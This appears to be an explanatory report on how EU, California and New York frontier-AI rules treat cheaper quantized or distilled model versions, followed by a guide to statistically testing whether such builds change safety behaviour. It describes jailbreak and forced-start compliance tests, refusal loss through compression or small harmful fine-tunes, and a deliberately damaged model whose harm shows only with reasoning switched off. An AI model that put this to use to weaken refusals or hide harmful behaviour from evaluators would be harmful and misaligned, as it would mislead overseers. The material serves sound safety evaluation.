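Once a model is released, the code also requires its developer to give outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. It does not require the same access to the cheapest or most widely used version, although its definition of a model includes widely used versions when the developer assesses systemic risk.

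### California's deadline and who it covers

Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card is enough if it contains this information.

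California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or other material modifications by the developer. The 405-billion-weight model is well below this threshold and would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach it. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover the model, although EU law presumes it poses systemic risk.

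Because the threshold is high, the law can require a timely card for a flagship but not for its cheaper sibling. In 2025, before the law took effect, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after release. A similar delay for a flagship trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would now break the law. Calling the model experimental would probably not excuse the delay, since the law exempts only access that a developer gives mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A cheaper sibling trained with less than 10²⁶ operations could still go months without a card. If that sibling was distilled from a larger model, nothing in the definition adds the operations used to train the larger model to the sibling's total.

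A developer's own quantized build of a frontier model is still a version of that model, so what the law requires depends on whether the developer has "substantially modified" it. The statute doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, and must follow that framework. One developer could therefore count a 4-bit build as a substantial modification while another doesn't, and both could comply. In a post about its own SB 53 framework, Anthropic also supports updating disclosures when a model is "substantially modified".

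An outsider who quantizes a frontier model isn't a frontier developer, which the law defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Even for frontier developers, the required assessments cover only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cheaper version would not need a new report just because it gives worse answers about self-harm or uses more stereotypes.

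The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A developer could break this rule by presenting the original model's biology results as tests of a cheaper version, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith.

### What New York removed

New York's RAISE Act once counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on the computation (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and signed those on 27 March 2026.

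The New York State Senate (2026) removed the distillation rule when it replaced the whole article with a text that closely follows California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms the removal. Summaries written before the amendment may still list the rule as law.

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition of a frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | Over 10²⁶ operations |
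| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered if its compute cost over $5 million | Covered only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself |
| Risk from running the model with more computing power | Developer's protocol had to describe how to test for it | No specific requirement |
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

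The old rule would have missed the smallest siblings anyway. The European Commission estimates in a worked example that 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips provide about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP of training. At that rate and $2 per chip-hour, training the 8-billion-weight student would cost about $160,000, and training a 70-billion-weight student on 11 trillion tokens would cost a little over $5 million. The rule would therefore have covered some mid-sized siblings, but only those distilled from a teacher above the frontier threshold.

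New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's phrase "substantially modified version" and leaves each large developer to explain how it applies that phrase. The state's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could ask developers which precision or setting they tested, without a new statute.

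### No federal rule to fill the gap

*What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, describes the development of frontier models as unregulated at the federal level in the first half of 2026. A U.S. House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules, but its stated purpose concerns training data and algorithms, not retesting cheaper versions.

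Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions a recent executive order by President Trump that aims to limit regulation by the states. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York finished amending the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it. The federal government has otherwise influenced releases informally, as when it asked OpenAI to begin GPT-5.6's release with a limited preview.

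### The case for counting compute

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule for a category of product without knowing which products belong to it. Training compute is one way to tell which AI models a law covers. It is a single number that a developer can estimate from the size of a model and the amount of training data, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

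Developers also know before training begins roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve the chips. This lets them notify a regulator and plan their safety tests early. Capability evaluations need a model to test, so a rule based only on their results couldn't apply until developers had spent most of the money.

Thresholds also keep the burden off small firms and volunteers. Someone who compresses a model for a laptop or fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions doesn't have to hire biosecurity experts. Without an exemption like this, many of the people who make open-weight models usable would probably stop publishing them.

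### Why it works badly for cheaper versions

Compute is only a proxy for capability. Aspen Digital objects that better data, architectures and training methods can improve a model without more compute, and that developers may design models to stay under the EU threshold instead of making them safer. Distillation is one way to do this.

Fixed thresholds can also become too broad. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they doubted that the 10²⁵ threshold would remain suitable, since it had covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that California's law may later cover developers it does not cover today.

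The Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself. In California, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the replacement, a yearly review of the definitions with recommendations. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

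Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem for quantized models. A limit low enough to cover the 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP calibration run would also cover anyone who fine-tuned the same model on about 87,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Nearly every hobbyist's experiment would become a regulated modification. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to how a change affects safety. Ten harmful training examples can destroy a model's refusals at trivial cost, while most careful 4-bit builds barely change them in English. Small fine-tuning runs are as exempt as quantization, so the one-third threshold doesn't favour efficiency changes over capability gains.

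### Rules based on deployment or inference

Lawmakers could instead require tests based on how widely people use a model. EU law already does this to a small extent, since the Commission can consider a model's reach, including its number of business users, when deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold. A stronger rule would require a behaviour evaluation whenever a model or build becomes the default in a major product or passes a set number of downloads. This would cover Luna and the most popular compressed files but exempt the many copies that hardly anyone uses.

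Such a rule would work better for the labs than for the open-weight community. OpenAI knows in advance which model it will make the default for free users, so it can test that model first. Nobody can predict which compressed files will become popular, and interest in an open model fades within weeks, so a test that starts when a file reaches 100,000 downloads might finish after most users have moved on. The rule would also have to specify who pays for the safety tests, because a volunteer who uploads files for free can't fund them and would probably delete a popular file instead.

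A rule based on inference compute could instead require new capability evaluations when a developer lets a model use much more computation on each task, as in a Pro mode, or when a price cut lets users run many more attempts for the same money. But it would miss quantization's effect on refusals, because a quantized model uses no more computation per answer than the original. Requiring developers to state the precision at which they tested a model would cost much less to comply with than either rule, and users of a 4-bit build would at least know whether the published results came from the version they were running.

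## How to test a cheaper version against its original

A tester can check whether a cheaper version behaves as safely as its original by giving both the same prompts and counting how many answers changed from safe to unsafe and how many changed the other way. A careless tester can easily report a change that isn't real or miss one that is. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) gives a good worked example.

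Kaya compared 4-bit versions of three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their 16-bit originals. In the "free start" test, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its own reply. In the "forced start" test, it received 562 plainly harmful requests and had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already agreed to help. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules in a private repository, not a public registry, before collecting the data they applied to.

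### Fix the build and the settings

The tester should first record exactly which files the test covers, ideally with a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does). The record should also give the quantization method, any calibration text, the measured bits per weight, the serving software and its version, the hardware, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the maximum reply length. Even the current date can matter, because Llama's chat template (the fixed text around a user's message) includes it. Kaya froze the date to keep the runs comparable.

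The software used to serve a model can reduce its performance more than compression does. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B running in vLLM scored 17.7% on a set of benchmarks where the original scored 57.2%. The researchers suspected a bug in vLLM, because the same build did much better in other software. Someone who had tested the build only in that other software would have approved it, and vLLM users would have got the much weaker performance.

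Using different software versions can also change the result in borderline cases. Ferrara first ran one low-precision build of Qwen on a different version of llama.cpp than the original model used. Among answers that continued the article, endorsements of the stereotype rose by 3.5 points. When Ferrara reran the build on the same version as the original, the rise was only 2.3 points, below the study's 3-point margin.

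### Choose tests that fit the change

A new, smaller model has new weights, so it needs its own behaviour evaluations and at least the easier capability evaluations. For a compressed model, the priority is to test behaviour: refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless requests that look harmful, and open-ended writing about social groups. For a model with unchanged weights, the main task is to check that the new software gives the same distribution of answers as the old software.

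Reducing reasoning effort needs more testing than other changes that leave the weights alone. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this damage deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models hide similar problems, but it is a good reason to run safety tests with reasoning both on and off.

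Two common shortcuts are testing only in English and testing only with short answers. English-only tests would have missed the losses Al Hakim and colleagues found in Arabic. Ferrara's short checks, which covered refusals and multiple-choice questions, together flagged every build that wrote fewer rebuttals among the articles it continued. But for the two builds that kept writing, the checks found shifts of only 3 to 8 points in other behaviours, while rebuttals had fallen by 25 to 28 points. None of the short checks caught the 2.8-bit build of Qwen, which often only repeated its prompt.

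### Add a version that should not differ

Kaya also tested an 8-bit version of each model, which predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original. In the forced-start test, only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's token for token, and the automatic judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts. But the overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, because nearly as many verdicts changed from harmful to harmless as from harmless to harmful.

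Without this control, a tester could present dozens of changed verdicts as evidence that compression had damaged the model. Random sampling changes even more verdicts. When Kaya sampled the original Llama twice, the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, nearly as many as the 19.4% for a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build. A single prompt that the original refused and the compressed version answered is therefore very weak evidence that compression damaged the model.

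A control can also reveal a faulty test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used two controls. One was strict speculative decoding, where any difference from the original model had to come from rounding, chance or a mistake in the experiment. This control exposed two defects in Kaplan's code. The other was a second sample from the original model, which is usually the easiest control to add.

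It also helps to include a version known to be worse, such as a copy with its refusals removed. If that copy scores about the same as the original, the test's result for a compressed version means little.

### Count the prompts that changed

On the 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the requests and its 4-bit build 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points. Kaya's counts imply this breakdown:

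| | 4-bit build fulfilled it | 4-bit build did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original fulfilled it | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

The paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the 67 prompts on which the two versions disagree, because the other 333 don't show which version complies more often. If compression had no overall effect, either version would be equally likely to be the one that complied on each of the 67. The expected count for each version would be 33.5, with a standard deviation of √67 ÷ 2, or about 4.1. The observed 54 is five standard deviations above that expected count. Kaya gives the exact probability of a split at least this uneven as 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in two million.

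The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If the 67 changed verdicts had split 34 to 33, there would have been no evidence of an overall shift.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. The standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points with pairing, but would be about 3.4 if the two sets of answers were treated as coming from unrelated prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision, since the tester only has to keep the result for each prompt, not just the averages.

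Llama's 4-bit build complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%). If the test had used only harmful prompts, the build would have looked like an improvement. The evidence for the extra refusals is weaker, because Kaya hadn't planned that comparison in advance and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way in the forced start, where harmful replies rose from 18.0% with the original to 24.2% with the 4-bit build. The 4-bit build alone gave a harmful reply on 68 prompts, and the original alone did on 33. Harmful replies did not clearly change for Qwen in the free start or for Llama in the forced start. The two settings mostly used different prompts, so the forced opening may not explain why Qwen's results differed between them.

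### Check the judge against people

Counting refusal phrases such as "I can't help" is easy but unreliable, because a model can apologise and then answer, or refuse in unusual words. The method couldn't work in Kaya's forced start, because the supplied opening came where a refusal phrase would normally appear.

Kaya used another language model to judge the replies, then labelled 800 of them by hand without knowing which version had written them. These included every pair on which the judge had given the two versions different verdicts, plus a random sample of the other pairs. Most of the hand labelling therefore goes to the pairs that determine the result of the paired test, while the random sample shows how often the judge is wrong on the other pairs.

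The judge missed many harmful replies, flagging 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies compared with 38.3% by the human labels. Most of the disagreement was over replies that had begun to comply when they reached the study's 128-token limit. The 4-bit build's increase in harmful replies was 6.2 percentage points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by the human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Both sets of labels show a rise, but its size is very uncertain, and Kaya was the only human labeller.

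Testing on more prompts reduces random noise, but it can't correct a judge that consistently misses one kind of harm. In Kaplan's study of output quality, the judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% to 12% of the variance in scores, and most of the rest came from the models answering differently each time. A tester with a limited budget should therefore label enough replies by hand to find which kinds of harm the judge misses, then spend the rest on more prompts.

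### Decide what difference would matter, then how many prompts

Before seeing any results, the tester should choose the smallest shift that would matter. Ferrara used 3 percentage points for bias, and Kaya used 5 to judge whether two versions were equivalent. The right choice depends on the harm. A provider might reasonably accept a larger shift in replies about gore than in those about self-harm.

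The number of prompts needed then depends on how often the two versions disagree. Miller and Kübler and colleagues give formulas that lead to the following approximation:

prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of prompts with changed verdicts ÷ shift².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Kaya's 67 changed verdicts out of 400 are 16.75%, so a shift of 3 points needs

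7.85 × 0.1675 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,460 prompts,

and a shift of 10 points needs

7.85 × 0.1675 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 130 prompts.

The exact version of the paired test is more conservative and needs roughly 1,530 and 150 prompts. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends a variant called the mid-p test, which avoids most of the extra prompts. If only 10% of verdicts change, about 870 prompts are enough to detect a 3-point shift.

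With 100 prompts, a tester could reliably detect only shifts of about 11 or 12 points or more. A tester who finds "no significant difference" in a small test could therefore easily have missed a serious problem. To show that two versions are close enough, the tester needs a 90% interval for the shift that falls entirely within the chosen margin. If verdicts change at Kaya's rate but the true shift is zero, that takes about 570 prompts for a margin of 5 points and 1,600 for a margin of 3.

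These numbers are counts of independent prompts. Five answers to each of 300 prompts give a more precise result than one answer each, but they don't count as 1,500 independent prompts, and neither do 300 prompts each reworded five ways. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake, as Miller warns, because it changes the behaviour being tested. If customers will use a high temperature, Prasad and Pal recommend reporting both the average and how stable the verdicts are across several samples.

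Testers can save money by dropping prompts whose result hardly ever changes. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on a 12,032-question benchmark and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the questions on which a 4-bit build's result differed from the original's. Safety testers would be wise to keep some requests that the original always refuses, since a badly damaged build might start answering them.

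Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired comparisons, includes a reanalysis of a public leaderboard. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In Kaya's study, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10 points more often than the original on a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts (p ≈ 0.0002). On the 400 new prompts, the rise was only 3.8 points and not significant after correction. Llama's fall held up on the new prompts, which is a good reason to believe it.

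### Ship, repair or withhold

With the margin fixed, the interval for the change in harmful answers leads to a decision.

| Interval for the change in harmful answers | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely inside the margin | Ship |
| Crosses the upper edge of the margin | Test more prompts |
| Entirely above the margin | Repair and retest, or withhold |
| Reaches below the lower edge of the margin | Check harmless requests for extra refusals before shipping |

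With a 5-point margin, the 4-bit Llama falls in the last row because its 95% interval runs from −14.0 to −6.2 points. Qwen2.5-3B's result in the forced start depends on who labels the replies. The interval from the judge's labels, 2.8 to 9.8 points, includes the margin, so more prompts are needed, while the interval from human labels is entirely above the margin.

Even so, whoever converted that Qwen build would have a weak case for withholding it. Anyone who runs the weights at home can remove the refusals directly, so forcing the model to begin its reply with chosen words isn't a realistic threat there. It is a greater concern for a company that hosts the model and lets customers write the start of its replies.

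The simplest fix is often to choose another build. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant shift after correction, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama. Any fix should be retested on new prompts, because if a converter tries ten builds on the same prompts and keeps the best one, that build's result will be partly due to luck.

### Why the number of bits is not enough

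Testing would be much easier if a build's size or its accuracy on ordinary text showed whether its refusals had changed. Kaya checked this by making altered copies of the two models whose refusals had changed. Kaya reversed the rounding errors in some copies and halved or doubled them in others. Six more copies had random errors of the same overall size as the real ones, three made by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights and three by drawing random noise.

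| Version compared with the original | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit build | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real errors, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real errors, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real errors, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random versions, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
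| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in harmful or fulfilled replies. On average, the random versions barely changed, whereas they would have shifted like the real build if any disturbance of this size had the same effect. Doubling the real build's rounding errors increased their effect, and reversing them appeared to produce the opposite effect. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding errors.

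The evidence for this is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions fell by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real shift, so part of the model's change may be a general response to disturbance. Six random versions are also too few to show the full range of possible effects.

The evidence against using bits per weight as a guide to safety is stronger. Two builds of Qwen2.5-3B both had 5.0 bits per weight, but harmful replies rose in only one of them, by 4.1 points. Likelihood, which measures how well a build predicts ordinary text, was no better a guide. Halving Llama's errors barely changed its likelihood but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. MXFP4 worsened Qwen's likelihood more than any other format in the comparison but didn't change its refusals.

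These results come from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, each giving one short reply per prompt without random sampling. Larger models may be less affected, and Kaya doesn't claim that 4-bit builds generally become safer or less safe. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that neither measure can replace a direct test.

### Light, medium and full tests

Retesting every version this thoroughly would be impractical, since a popular model can have dozens of compressed versions. The amount of testing can depend on how many people will use a version and how much it differs from the original. The table lists three suggested levels of testing, each including the one before it.

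| Change | Light | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, smaller model | 150 harmful requests and the flagship's easier capability evaluations | 1,500 prompts, including harmless lookalikes, long conversations and the main languages | Every test the flagship took, including those by outside testers |
| Compressed weights | 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless lookalikes, some not in English | 1,500 prompts, open-ended writing and human labels | More languages, several samples per prompt and capability evaluations |
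| Same weights, served differently | Comparison of answers with a second run of the original | 150 harmful requests at the lowest and highest reasoning effort | 1,500 prompts at each effort, larger token budgets and checks for timing leaks |

A light test can detect only large failures, so it suits versions that few people use. A version should get at least the medium test if it becomes the default in a product or is one of the most downloaded copies of a popular model. A lab releasing a new small model to the public should run the full test.

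A medium test needs a modest amount of computing. Kaya's logged runs took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory, and covered all three models and dozens of altered versions. Ferrara's much larger models needed 457 hours on Nvidia A40 graphics cards, or about 30 hours for each of 15 builds. The refusal and multiple-choice checks took only 26 of those 457 hours. Neither total includes the time people spent labelling replies, and Ferrara's also excludes the automatic judges.

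Kadadekar proposes a screening score for choosing which builds to test further. A model that refuses reliably tends to open its refusals in the same few ways, and damaged builds often lose this regularity. The score combines changes in the variety of these openings with changes in the length of refusals. Among 45 builds, it flagged all ten that refused far less often but maintained their quality, and it marked 23 of the others as low risk. Testers still have to collect answers to harmful requests, but no judge has to read them. Kadadekar set the cut-off using the same 45 builds, so testers would have to recalibrate it for other models, and a low score doesn't prove that a build is safe.

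### Naming the version tested

In Tech Policy Press, Ferrara proposed that every evaluation record the precision and configuration of the model tested. This would take almost no extra work, because the tester already has the information. Ferrara also wants developers to retest compressed versions for bias in open-ended answers and in more than one language, which would take far more work.

The objection that retesting is impractical applies to a request for new tests, but not to a request to disclose which version was tested. A converter who can't afford any tests can still write "safety results are for the 16-bit original; this build is untested". Disclosure is harder for hosted services, because a provider may change its software every week and might not want competitors to know how it serves its models. It could still publish the configuration it tested and say whether the precision, reasoning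 effort or safeguards have changed since then.
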